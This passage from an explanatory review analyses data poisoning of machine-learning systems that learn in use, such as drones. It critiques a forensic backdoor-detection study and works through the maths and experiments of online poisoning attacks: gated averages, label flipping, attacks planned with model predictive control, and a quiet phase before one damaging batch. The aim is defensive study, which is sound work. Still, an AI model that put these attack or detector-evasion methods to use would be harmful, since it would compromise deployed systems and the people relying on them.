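The 48 cases consist of four missions on four autopilot versions, each at three bandwidths. FIRA attributed 46 of them correctly, or 95.8%. The three bandwidths for each combination share the same true cause and the same true chain of modules, so it would be fairer to count 16 independent attacks than 48. The researchers investigated each attack over three radio links.

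One miss occurred in a landing mission at the lowest bandwidth for that task. The scan detected that the network was poisoned and flagged two output categories as affected, but neither had caused the crash. With more groups of weights, it found the category that had. The paper also gives a figure of 97.9% (47 of 48), probably because the scan detected poisoning in 47 cases, including this one, but traced the crash to it in 46.

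The other miss came in a target-following mission, where the scan flagged the network at 0.1 and 0.3 megabits per second but passed it as clean at 0.2. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the additional groups sent at 0.2, which had kept their normal behaviour and masked the signs of poisoning in the top-ranked groups. But FIRA sends groups in order of rank, so the transfer at 0.3 should have included those same groups, and the scan succeeded there. The scan also had no trouble with the same mission at 0.2 on the other three autopilot versions. It looks more like the scan was close to its limit, where small differences decide the outcome.

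FIRA was less successful at identifying every poisoned category. In the landing missions it found 55% of them, and it never found them all in any one case. The results table lists 60 findings over twelve landing cases, an average of five per case. Five out of nine possible wrong answers is 55.6%, so the researchers apparently counted all nine as poisoned. Their claim that higher bandwidth reveals more poisoned categories holds for only one autopilot version in the table, where the number found rose from two to six. On each of the other three, FIRA found fewer categories at the highest bandwidth than at one of the lower settings. On both ArduPilot versions, it found the most, seven, at the lowest bandwidth.

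For navigation, the table lists one true error, in which the network mistook category 0 for category 2. In all twelve cases, the scan also flagged inputs from category 1 as affected. The poisoning may have spread to category 1, or the scan may have raised the same false alarm twelve times.

### No crash without an attack

All 48 crashes involved a poisoned network, as Huang and colleagues state in their abstract. Their results table has columns for true positives and false negatives but none for false positives. A rule that attributed every crash to online learning would have been right all 48 times. The study therefore shows that FIRA usually recognises a poisoned network, but not how often it would attribute a crash to a network that didn't cause it.

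The paper does not test whether FIRA can tell cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical problems. Its design allows for wind and drained batteries as other explanations, but none of the 48 drones crashed because of either. Georgia Tech's June 2026 announcement, *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes*, nevertheless states that FIRA "distinguished cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical issues" in tests.

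The material released for others to rerun does not fill the gap. Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues (2026), in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, provide the landing network and the data for one version of PX4. One of their scripts updates the clean network with clean weights and measures its accuracy, but the appendix lists no crash without poisoning. The release earned the badge for reproduced results, according to secartifacts, the site that lists such material for the conference. The badge supports the landing figures but does not cover the other three missions.

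The researchers had rebuilt twelve networks from before the poisoning, at three bandwidths for each of the four missions, and they report the accuracy of all twelve. Running the scan on these networks would have given a first, rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Even twelve clean results would be compatible with a true rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

Some false alarms seem likely. The timeline does little to prevent them, because the network steers the drone throughout the flight, so a trace backwards from the motors will usually pass through it whatever went wrong. Even if a gust of wind throws the drone off course, the trace will include the network's last command. Whether to raise an alarm therefore depends on the scan.

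Scans of this kind sometimes flag clean networks. In tests of ABS, some clean networks that sorted pictures of animals and vehicles scored up to 80%, because a pattern resembling antlers, which no attacker had planted, made them label most images as deer. *DeBackdoor* (2025) reports a similar case with handwritten digits, where small changes made other digits pass for an 8. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues encountered the problem throughout a multi-year US intelligence programme on backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), they call such weaknesses natural trojans and trace them to shortcuts in ordinary training data, such as cows that always stand on grass.

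A drone that learns in flight is likely to pick up such shortcuts because it trains on many similar frames from one place. After the drone follows a white van for ten minutes, its network might treat any white patch as the target. A scan would find that pattern but would not show whether someone had intended it. Investigators can also scan the network as it was at takeoff. If only the updated network has the weakness, it arose during the flight, though not necessarily from an attack.

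High scores are harder to interpret when a network has few categories. Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from a public collection without knowing whether any had a backdoor. Among the 15 that estimated age in eight groups, the median score was 26%, and one network stood out at 88%. Among the 15 that sorted faces into two sexes, the median was 71% and the highest score was 86%. With only two possible answers, a pattern that disrupts one will often produce the other. The obstacle and target-following results list only two categories, so a high score there would be weaker evidence of a backdoor than in the landing mission.

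The low success rates in the hybrids add to the doubt. ABS looks for triggers that work on nearly every image, yet the triggers in the rebuilt networks worked at most a quarter of the time, and the scan still flagged 47 of 48. The scan may be more sensitive than its design suggests, or its cut-off may have been so low that clean networks would exceed it too. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) notes that ABS depends on a threshold that must be set using known examples, and sets it so that 5% of clean networks are flagged. Such a threshold may not carry over to networks with a different training history, and every flight gives a learning drone a training history of its own. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a different scan, for language models, at first flagged two clean models because they had trained at a quarter of the usual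 learning rate. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

Even a modest false alarm rate would matter, because poisoning is probably a rare cause of crashes. Suppose it causes 10 in every 1,000 crashes, and FIRA identifies almost all of those but also wrongly attributes 5% of the others to poisoning. It would then report about 60 poisonings, and an accident investigator who relied on those reports would be wrong about 50 of them.

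Even a correct finding of poisoning would not establish why the drone crashed. The scan can show that a network had a backdoor, but the drone never transmits its camera frames, so nobody can check whether the trigger was in view before the crash. A drone with a poisoned network can also crash because its battery ran out. To separate these cases, a test would need crashes with a mechanical fault, in drones with clean networks and in drones with poisoned ones, as well as crashes in which a clean network made a mistake.

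### How far the results carry over to real drones

All the flights took place in simulation. A simulated camera produces cleaner images than a real one on a vibrating aircraft, and experiments with physical objects have shown how much a trigger's effect can depend on distance and angle. The autopilot software ran on a workstation, so the researchers did not test how fast a drone's own small computer could retrain the network in flight. They describe how to repeat the work with a real aircraft but have not done so.

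Every network in the study was a MobileNetV2 that learned from camera images. Huang and colleagues expect their grouping by channels to suit other convolutional networks, which, like MobileNetV2, interpret an image by combining small local patterns. For transformers, the other main family of image networks, they suggest grouping by attention heads instead, and leave testing to later work.

Before take-off, FIRA also chooses which groups of weights to monitor, based on their importance in the network at that point. The researchers acknowledge that other groups may become influential during the flight. If an attack works mainly through those groups, the weights that would reveal it stay on the drone.

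## How far can many small updates move a model?

The drone experiments do not show how the damage grew from one update to the next, or whether it would have levelled off. Both can be calculated exactly for a running average, which is what the toy tracker used to learn the brightness of a vehicle. Each new reading z moved the tracker's estimate θ by η(z − θ), a fixed fraction η of the gap between them.

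Suppose the tracker's designers add an update gate, so that a reading changes the average θ only if it is within a distance r of θ. We measure brightness relative to the vehicle's true value, so genuine readings average 0 and θ starts at 0. An attacker who supplies a share ν (the Greek letter nu) of the readings and wants to push θ as high as possible should set each poisoned reading to θ + r, the highest value the gate allows.

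### Where push and pull balance

A poisoned reading raises the average by ηr, wherever the average happens to be. A genuine reading changes it by η(z − θ), which comes to −ηθ on average. Weighting these two changes by how often they occur gives the expected change per reading:

η[νr − (1 − ν)θ]

The attacker's push, νr, stays constant, while the pull of the genuine readings grows with θ. Apart from random jitter, the average comes to rest where the two are equal:

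θ = rν/(1 − ν)

If the attacker supplies 5% of the readings, the average ends up 0.053r from the truth. At 20%, it ends up 0.25r away. The step size η doesn't affect this final error, so a system that learns more slowly reaches the same error later. With ν at 20% and η at 0.01, the average moves halfway to its final value in about 87 readings, or about 1.5 seconds of video at 60 frames per second. With η at 0.001, that takes about 14 seconds.

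An attacker who gets little feedback cannot aim exactly at the edge of the gate, and the gate rejects any reading that lands beyond it. Aiming at θ + r/2 makes rejection less likely, but each accepted reading then moves the average half as far as a reading at the edge would.

### When the gate rejects genuine readings

The formula assumes that the gate accepts every genuine reading, however far the average has moved. But the gate moves with the average. As θ rises, the gate's lower edge rises too and eventually excludes the lowest genuine readings, which pull the average back the most.

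Suppose the genuine readings are spread evenly between −r and r, so that the gate only just admits them all at the start. When the average has reached θ, the gate rejects a share θ/2r of them. The rest lie evenly between θ − r and r, with a mean of θ/2, and the expected change per reading becomes:

η[νr − (1 − ν)θ(2r − θ)/4r]

For small shifts, the pull is half as strong as before, so an attacker with 5% of the readings moves the average 0.111r instead of 0.053r. The pull is strongest at θ = r and weakens beyond that. If the attacker supplies more than 20% of the readings, the push exceeds the pull at every θ, and the average keeps climbing until the gate accepts only the attacker's readings.

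The simple formula holds up to a larger share of attacker readings if the genuine readings are less spread out. If they lie between −r/2 and r/2, the formula is exact until the attacker supplies a third of all readings. Above a third, the average again moves away without limit.

Tightening the gate therefore does not always help. If the genuine readings lie within a distance s of the truth and the attacker supplies 20% of all readings, a gate of width r = 2s limits the shift to 0.5s. Doubling the width to 4s allows a shift of s. Narrowing it to s allows the same shift, and any unlucky run of readings can then also make the average escape.

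### When every reading comes from the attacker

With ν = 1, nothing pulls the average back, so it rises by ηr with every reading, without limit. If η is 0.01, the average has moved by r after 100 readings and by 10r after 1,000. Every one of those readings passed the gate because it was only r away from the average at that moment, and the gate doesn't limit how far the average moves in total.

This case is less extreme for a camera than it sounds. A busy website gets requests from thousands of strangers, so a single attacker usually accounts for a small share of them. But a drone that follows one vehicle learns that vehicle's appearance only by watching it, and the driver can change how it looks in every frame.

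### A gate that stays in place

The designers could instead fix the gate at the original centre, so that it accepts readings between −r and r however the average moves. The highest reading the attacker can get accepted is then r, the expected change is η(νr − θ), and the average settles at νr. Even an attacker who supplies every reading cannot push it past r.

| Share of readings from the attacker | Moving gate that accepts every genuine reading | Moving gate, genuine readings spread evenly from −r to r | Fixed gate |
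|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053r | 0.111r | 0.05r |
| 10% | 0.111r | 0.255r | 0.10r |
| 20% | 0.25r | r, on the brink of escape | 0.20r |
| 25% | 0.333r | no limit | 0.25r |
| 50% | r | no limit | 0.50r |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | r |

If dusk darkens the vehicle by 2r, a fixed gate rejects most of the genuine readings, and the tracker stops learning just when its model needs updating. A moving gate can follow this gradual change, but it also follows gradual changes made by an attacker.

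### What Kloft and Laskov proved

The tracker is a one-dimensional version of a learner that Kloft and Laskov analysed mathematically in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). The learner, a centroid anomaly detector, spots unusual data, such as malicious requests to a web server. It keeps the average, or centroid, of the data it has accepted and raises an alarm about any point more than a distance r from the centroid. Each accepted point updates the centroid, while r stays fixed.

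The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious point outside this range, so it tries to drag the centroid towards that point. Like a scene-only attacker, it can add data but not edit existing data. It also knows the algorithm and all the algorithm's data. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, which is the distance the centroid has moved towards the malicious point divided by r.

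How fast D can grow depends on how much past data the detector keeps. If it keeps everything, each new point counts for less than the one before. Nelson and Joseph derived a bound for this case in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov prove it in a different way. When the attacker adds i points to n original ones, D is at most ln(1 + i/n), so a displacement of D takes at least n(e^D − 1) points. Starting from 1,000 original points, the attacker needs about 1,700 to move the centroid by one radius, 19,000 for three and 147,000 for five. D still has no upper limit, and a detector that keeps everything also responds more and more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of online learning.

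If the detector gives its data a constant total weight of n points, and the attacker supplies every new point, then D = i/n. This is the running average with η = 1/n, and a displacement of five radii takes 5,000 points instead of 147,000. Dropping a random old point for each new one gives the same result on average. In simulations, displacement also grew linearly when the detector dropped the old point most similar to the new one, although this rule had looked safer because it preserves more variety. With high-dimensional data, displacement grew faster under this rule than under the plain average.

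The picture changes when the attacker controls only part of the data. In this theorem, each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν. Genuine points are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, whose mean is the original centroid and whose points all lie within r of it. The detector accepts every genuine point even after the centroid has moved. The expected displacement after i points is then:

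D = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] × ν/(1 − ν)

The part in square brackets grows from 0 towards 1, so the upper limit is ν/(1 − ν), where the running average settles. On average, an attack of any length cannot reach a malicious point further than r/(1 − ν) from the original centroid. The journal's statement of this condition has the inequality reversed.

Kloft and Laskov checked the formula in ten simulated runs with ν = 0.05, n = 100,000 and half a million new points. The displacement closely followed the predicted curve, which ends at about 0.052. But the simulation, like the formula, assumed that every genuine point is accepted. It therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't test that assumption, which is the one most likely to fail. The large n also kept random variation small. With n = 100, their bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of about 0.075, which is larger than the displacement.

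They then dropped the assumption. In the revised model, the detector rejects genuine points that fall outside its range, but returns to its original state if it rejects more than a share α of them. As long as the genuine data are symmetric along the direction of the attack, the expected displacement is at most:

[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν at 5% and α at 1%, this gives 0.063, not much more than 0.053. In the example with evenly spread readings, the gate rejects 1% of the genuine ones when θ reaches 0.02r, so this rule would intervene long before the average reached 0.111r. Applying the rule requires identifying which rejected readings were genuine, which a drone may be unable to do in flight.

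### How small a shift can matter

A displacement of 0.05 or 0.15 is enough for some attackers. In a preprint of the same paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) trained the detector on 1,000 real web requests and measured how far 20 kinds of attack on web servers lay outside the range it accepted. The distances were between 0.06r and 0.18r. The formula predicts that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get these attacks accepted. For an attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, simulated poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The theory therefore worked well on real network data, even though such data need not meet its assumptions.

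An attacker who controlled all the traffic had an easier task. The detector in this case started with 250 requests and always dropped the most similar one. Each of the 20 attacks needed at most 35% of that starting number in poisoned requests.

These attackers push in one chosen direction. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead considers an attacker who sees every update and only wants the average to be wrong. This attacker can push whichever way chance has already moved the average. The poisoned points must stay within a set distance of the true mean, which amounts to a fixed gate. The paper shows how to compute an upper limit on the long-run average squared error under any attack strategy, and a similar limit for linear classifiers. In tests on linear image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, none of three kinds of attack exceeded the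 limit. The paper leaves deep networks to future work.

A shift that levels off still persists while the attack continues. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a related result for methods that train a model on a series of tasks and penalise large departures from the previous model. If the attacker shifts the data in a constant share of the tasks, in some cases no such method can guarantee that the error shrinks to zero. They attribute this to the learner being unable to tell the attacker's shift from a real change.

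An error that never reaches zero can still be small, like the 0.053r error in the running average. The direction of the poison also matters. Hu and Duan prove that learning can still converge when an attacker poisons many tasks, as long as the noise is limited and has no consistent direction. In the running average, for example, if the poisoned readings are split evenly between θ + r and θ − r, their errors cancel out on average.

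### When a gradual shift causes a sudden failure

So far, the damage has grown smoothly with the attacker's share. In a classifier it may not grow smoothly, because the parameters may move a long way before any answers change. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) shows this with a teacher-student analysis. A fixed teacher model correctly labels a stream of examples, and a student model learns from the stream, using each example once. An attacker changes the labels before they reach the student, to draw it towards a target model.

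The strength of each change is a number a, where 0 leaves the correct label alone and 1 replaces it with the target's label. The student's position d is 0 when it matches the teacher and 1 when it matches the target. In the simplest case, a linear student with very large batches, the student eventually fits the altered labels, so d = a. The attacker wants to bring the student close to the target without changing the labels much. In the long run, this means choosing a to minimise

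Ca² + (1 − a)²

where C sets the cost of changing labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives Ca = 1 − a, and therefore:

d = a = 1/(C + 1)

The strength of the attack is 1/C. If C is 4, the student settles a fifth of the way to the target, and if C is 1, it settles halfway.

If the target gives the opposite of every correct answer, the student's weights are 1 − 2d times the teacher's. As d grows towards 0.5, the weights shrink but keep their sign, so the student still classifies every input correctly. Once d passes 0.5, the sign flips and every answer is wrong. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% at C = 1.01, where d is 0.4975, to zero at C = 0.99, where d is 0.5025. The paper's printed formula for accuracy swaps these two cases, but its graphs show them correctly.

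Smaller batches make the student jitter, which smooths the collapse, but they also help an attacker who looks only one update ahead. For normally distributed inputs and batches of P examples, the student then settles on average at:

d = 1/[CP/(P + 2) + 1]

With C = 1, this gives 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.52 for batches of 32, the size the simulated drones used. The attacker can fit the change to a single example, but has to use the same value of a for every example in a batch.

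Margiotta and colleagues found the same collapse on real images. They trained logistic regression and LeNet, a small image network, to tell handwritten ones from sevens. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, they retrained only the last layer to tell cats from dogs. In all four models, accuracy fell sharply once the attack passed a critical strength, although the LeNet results come from single runs.

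If an attacker can alter only a share ρ of each large batch, d falls to 1/(C/ρ + 1), which is 0.17 for C = 1 and ρ = 20%. To push the student halfway with that share, the attacker would need a = 2.5, meaning labels that overshoot the target. Labels that can only be right or wrong cannot overshoot, so a is at most 1 and d cannot exceed ρ, just as the fixed gate keeps the average within νr. In the linear case, an attacker therefore has to flip at least half of the labels to cause the collapse.

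The attacker in this analysis sees the student's weights and edits labels directly, so the critical strength does not predict what an attacker who can only change the scene would need. The finding that accuracy can stay perfect while the parameters move most of the way to failure applies more widely.

### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network has far more parameters than a running average, but close to a well-trained state the same balance between push and pull can apply. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive it for any model whose loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum on clean data. If a small share ν of the data is poison, the minimum moves by about:

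−νH⁻¹g

The push is g, the gradient of the loss on the poison minus the gradient on clean data, both taken at the old minimum. The pull is H, the curvature of the clean loss, or how steeply that loss rises as the parameters leave the minimum. For the running average with poison at a fixed value r, H is 1 and g is −r, so the shift is νr, which is the fixed gate's resting point.

The curvature of a network's loss differs from one direction to another. The same push moves the parameters a hundred times as far in a direction with curvature 0.01 as in one with curvature 1. If the clean data carry no information about a parameter, the curvature in its direction is zero, so nothing pulls the parameter back and the formula no longer applies.

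A trigger can create this situation. In the toy landing model, frames without the attacker's marking leave the marking's weight unchanged. If every frame that shows the marking trains the model to answer "pad", the weight keeps growing, though ever more slowly, and the attacker's share of the frames affects only how fast it grows. The reassuring limits for small ν depend on genuine data continuing to correct the same parameter that the attacker is pushing, so they do not rule out a backdoor.

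Self-labelling can stop genuine data from pulling the model back, even when the data contain the relevant feature. Genuine readings pull the running average back because the camera measures them independently of θ, but the labels a network gives its own data depend on its current parameters.

In large networks, overall quality also declines differently than the formula predicts. Under the smooth theory, the loss on clean data rises with the square of ν, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage instead followed a non-integer power of ν, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They hypothesize that training ends before the parameters have settled in the flattest directions. These models learned from a fixed mixture of clean and corrupted text, so the results provide little evidence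 about updates during use.

The distance r has no obvious counterpart in a network either. A gate may check the model's confidence, or how similar a new image is to earlier ones, but an image that looks ordinary can still cause a large update. A confidence gate also depends on the parameters it is meant to protect, so it changes when they do. *T-SiamTPN*, the drone tracker with five templates, never changes one of them, which gives it a partial anchor.

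If no update moves a model's parameters by more than δ, then T updates cannot move them by more than Tδ. This limit is crude but holds for every model, and T can grow quickly. A network that updates after every 32 frames from a camera recording 60 frames per second makes 1,125 updates in ten minutes. Even if each update could change the weights by only 0.1% of their original size, that many updates in the same direction could shift them by 112.5% of it.

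A learning rule that also shrinks the parameters at every update does limit how large they can grow. In the linear classifiers that Bose and colleagues studied, each update multiplies the parameter vector by 1 − ση and then adds a vector no longer than η, so the parameter vector can never grow longer than 1/σ if it starts shorter than that. As σ rises from 0.003 to 0.06, the range they tried, this limit falls from 333 to 17, while each input has a length of at most 1. An attacker could reverse many of the classifier's answers without bringing the parameters near the limit.

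## How does poisoning during operation differ from poisoning before training?

An attacker who poisons data before training has to finish before training starts and usually sees no result until the developer releases the model. When a system learns during operation, the attacker has many small opportunities to poison it, with time to react between them. The table compares typical forms of both attacks.

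| | Offline poisoning | In-flight poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A route into the training set, such as a public image collection | Presence in a scene that the system records while it learns |
| Control of labels | Often direct, though some attacks leave the labels correct | Indirect, through a second sensor or the model's own mistakes |
| Order of data | Usually lost, because training shuffles the data | Preserved, so the attacker can choose when to act |
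| Feedback to the attacker | Little or none before release | The system's outward behaviour after each update |
| Time available | Weeks or months of preparation, then no further changes | As long as the system stays in the scene |
| Persistence | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Can fade as genuine data arrive, or last if nothing corrects it |
| Evidence left | A stored dataset and the released model | Whatever the system happened to save or transmit |
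| Chances to intervene | Before training, before release and after it | At each update, usually with no person watching |

Periodic retraining, as in the billboard experiment, falls between the two columns.

### Reach, share and inspection

Poisoning before training affects every copy of the model. Someone who slips images into a popular public collection may affect thousands of products, while someone standing near a drone affects only that drone, unless several machines share what they learn. But the person near the drone doesn't need to get poisoned data past the developer.

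Poison introduced during operation can be a small share of all the data a model has learned from and still be everything it learns from for a while. In an example from *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a model trains on 40 passes through clean data and then on two passes in which every item is poisoned, so the poison makes up only 2/42 of the total, or 4.76%. Most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, which makes them a poor fit for models that learn one task after another, according to *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025).

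A developer with a finished dataset has time to search it, but the search may fail. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text shows no sign of it. Their poison survived eleven defences that filter or rewrite the data, including one that had another model paraphrase every sample. Knowing exactly how they had placed the poison did not help to filter it out. They recommend auditing the trained model as well. For a frozen model, one thorough audit before release covers everything users will get, but if a model updates every few seconds, an audit covers only the version tested.

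### Why the order of the data matters

The position of an item in the data can matter a great deal to an online learner, which typically sees each item once, but it matters little in offline training, which usually passes over shuffled data many times.

In the running average from earlier, with a step size of 0.01 and a stream of 400 readings, the last reading contributes 1% of the final estimate. The first reading also contributed 1% when it arrived, but each of the 399 later updates reduced that contribution by a hundredth of its value, leaving 0.018%. An attacker who cares only about the final estimate can therefore shift it 55 times as far by poisoning the last reading as by making the same change to the first.

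If the attacker instead wants all 400 estimates made during the stream to be wrong, the best time to attack is the beginning of the stream rather than the end, even though the learner and the data are the same. The first reading affects all 400 estimates, and its contributions add up to 0.98, while the last reading affects only one estimate and contributes 0.01.

Wang and Chaudhuri call these two goals semi-online and fully online. The semi-online goal suits an attack on a company that trains a classifier on a stream of data and uses only the final version. The fully online goal suits an attack on a tool that people rely on while it learns, such as one that predicts share prices. Either goal can apply to a drone. An attacker who wants the drone to miss a landing pad needs the model to be wrong only at the moment of landing, but an attacker who wants to disrupt a long pursuit needs the model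 to be wrong for most of the flight.

They tested both goals on two-class linear classifiers, using streams of 400 items. The data came from four sources: artificial two-dimensional points, handwritten ones and sevens, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam and ordinary email. Each classifier started from a version trained on separate data and reached more than 90% accuracy when nobody interfered. The attacker could rewrite up to K items but had to keep every feature between −1 and 1, which ruled out extreme values.

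Wang and Chaudhuri compared three ways to choose which items to alter. The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever item would produce the largest gain. The interval attack searches for the best run of K consecutive items to alter. Teach-and-reinforce alters some items at the very beginning to teach the classifier something false, then spreads its remaining alterations evenly over the stream to stop genuine data from undoing it. With 40 alterations, for example, it might change the first ten items and then every thirteenth.

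The incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage to the final classifier, while teach-and-reinforce worked best against all the classifiers along the way. The positions that the first two attacks chose also depended on how the learner's step size changed over time:

| Step size at update t | Goal: final classifier | Goal: every classifier along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
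| Slow decay, proportional to 1/√t | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay, proportional to 1/t | Start | Start |

The spread-out positions came from the incremental attack on the two image datasets. The running average may be the reason. A reading halfway through the stream still contributes 0.87 in total, not much less than the first, so an attacker gains little by putting all the poisoned readings at the start.

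All three attacks worked better against fast decay than against the other schedules. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that the classifier then depends too heavily on a few early items. If the running average uses a step size of 0.1/t, the fourth reading counts about 64 times as much in the final estimate as the four-hundredth. Designers shrink the step size so that a model settles, which protects it from late poison but leaves a short period at the start when a few bad examples can do lasting harm.

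For comparison, Wang and Chaudhuri tested one attacker who prepared poison by an offline method and inserted it at random positions in the stream, and another who flipped labels. Both did worse than the best attack designed for a stream. The stream attacks generally succeeded, but they were not very effective on the artificial points. The paper shows the accuracies as curves averaged over eight runs, without a table of values.

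These attackers knew the entire stream before it began. Someone watching a drone doesn't know what it will film next, so they may not get the gain from perfect timing.

### Planning without knowing the future

Zhang and colleagues removed the need for that knowledge by treating an attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. The state at step t consists of the model's current parameters θ(t) and the genuine item z(t) that has just arrived. The action a(t) is the item the attacker passes to the learner in place of z(t). The learner then computes θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), a(t)), and the next genuine item arrives.

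Each step has a running cost:

g = λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from z(t) to a(t))

The weight λ is how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the effort or risk of altering data. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of all future costs, with the cost k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ was 0.99 in the experiments, so a cost 100 steps away counted 37% as much as an immediate one.

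The attacker can't compute the best plan because that requires knowing the distribution of the genuine data. But the attacker can simulate future items by sampling from those seen so far, then plan a sequence of changes for them. The attacker makes only the first change, waits for the next real item and plans again, a method called model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also tried training a neural network once, before the attack, to choose an action for any state.

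Their simplest experiment used a learner that groups numbers into two clusters. It keeps a centre for each cluster and moves the centres slightly towards every new number, the nearer one more. The true centres were −1 and +1, and the learner started at −2 and +2. The attacker wanted to drive the centres outwards to −3 and +3, while genuine data pulled them inwards. After 500 steps, the total costs were:

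| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy, considers only the current step | 3,372 |
| Replans at every step | 1,265 |
| Network trained in advance | 1,267 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker achieved 11% of the possible saving, and the attacker who replanned achieved 99.6%. A single altered number moves a centre by at most 1% of the distance between the two, so the immediate benefit of a large change is too small to justify making it, even though the benefit lasts for many steps. Both planned attacks made large changes early, then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place, much like teach-and-reinforce.

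Ten further tests on real data, half with this kind of clustering and half with a linear classifier, gave similar results. The greedy attack was barely better than no attack in any of them. Replanning matched the attacker who knew the future in all seven tests where it looked 80 steps ahead. In the other three, where computing time limited it to 20 steps, the network trained in advance did better. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for 300 items, or nearly five minutes per item, which is generous by the standards of a drone.

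They also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by not knowing the true distribution. If the estimated distribution differs from it by ε, measured as the sum of all differences in probability, the extra cost is at most:

γ × C × ε / (1 − γ)²

C is the highest possible cost of one step. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives 9,900 × C × ε. The total discounted cost can never exceed 100 × C, so the formula improves on that limit only when ε is below about 0.01. For data drawn from a finite set, a second theorem shows that the extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations. With only 100 distinct items, the attacker would need about 1.4 million observations before that theorem, at 95% confidence, ruled out any possible value of the extra cost. The attackers in the real-data tests had seen only 1,000 items beforehand, yet they came close to the best possible result. At least for these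 simple learners, keeping future data unpredictable offers much less protection than the theorem alone suggests.

### A quiet phase before one damaging batch

An attacker can also delay the visible damage until the end. Pang and colleagues divide the attack into a long phase that barely changes the model's accuracy and a single last batch that lowers it.

A toy model with two parameters shows how a model can become fragile without giving different answers. It outputs the product u × v, and the correct output is 1. One version has u = 1 and v = 1, and another has u = 10 and v = 0.1, so both are correct. Each version then learns from one bad example with a target output of 0, using a squared-error loss of ½(uv − 0)² and a step size of 0.01. The first version moves to u = 0.99, v = 0.99, and its output drops to 0.98. The second moves to u = 9.999, v = 0, and its output drops to 0. An attacker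 could have slowly moved the parameters from the first version to the second while keeping every answer correct until that update.

In a large network, the attack searches for such a state with gradients. When the model trains on a batch, its loss on ordinary data changes by approximately:

−η × (gradient on ordinary data) · (gradient on the batch)

The dot is the scalar product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. It is normally positive, so training on a batch also lowers the loss on ordinary data. During the quiet phase, the attacker alters the training images so that the model stays accurate while this product becomes negative for the last batch. Learning from that batch then makes the model worse on ordinary data.

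Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first trained ResNet-18 on clean images for 20,000 updates. These are the accuracies just before and just after the model learned from the last batch:

| What the attacker altered | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.38% | 84.07% |
| Images in the last batch only | 83.38% | 80.52% |
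| Images in the quiet phase only | 80.90% | 76.94% |
| Images in both | 81.16% | 70.13% |
| Updates that devices sent to a shared model | 82.09% | 27.66% |

The paper's headline result, the collapse to 27.66%, comes from federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send the resulting updates to a central server. In that setting, the attacker edits the updates directly. When the attacker could edit only images, the last batch lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. In one variant, the drop reached 12 points because the attacker also raised the optimiser's momentum, which controls how strongly past updates carry over into the next one. Momentum is a setting in the training software, so someone who only supplies images could not change it.

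The quiet phase does more damage the longer it lasts. In the federated tests, a clean last batch after 50 quiet updates left the model at 84.12% accuracy, and the same kind of batch after 500 left it at 41.71%. Damage also increases with the share of poisoned data. In one series with edited images, accuracy dropped 12 points when the attacker altered every image in a batch and about 6 points when the attacker altered a tenth of them.

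Unlike a backdoor, this attack damages the model when the last batch is learned, and it affects how the model handles ordinary inputs afterwards. To prepare it, the attacker needs the current weights at every update and must know in advance what the last batch will contain.

### When a model influences its own future data

In the experiments so far, the stream of genuine data did not depend on the model. For a moving robot it does, because what the robot has learned affects where it goes, which determines what it learns next.

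Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two paths and rates each by how well its wheels grip. It starts with the correct ratings, 0.8 for path A and 0.6 for path B. It always takes the path with the higher rating, and after each trip it moves that rating a tenth of the way towards the new measurement. Someone spills soap on path A, so the wheels slip and each trip measures 0. After three trips, A's rating has fallen to 0.58 and the robot switches to B. The next rain washes the soap away. One normal trip along A would now raise its rating to 0.605, and the robot would choose A again, but it never makes that trip because B's rating is still higher.

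Every measurement in this example was correct when the robot took it. In the running average, genuine readings kept pulling the estimate back towards the truth, but here three bad readings were enough to stop the robot from getting genuine ones. A robot that occasionally tried the lower-rated path would discover the change.

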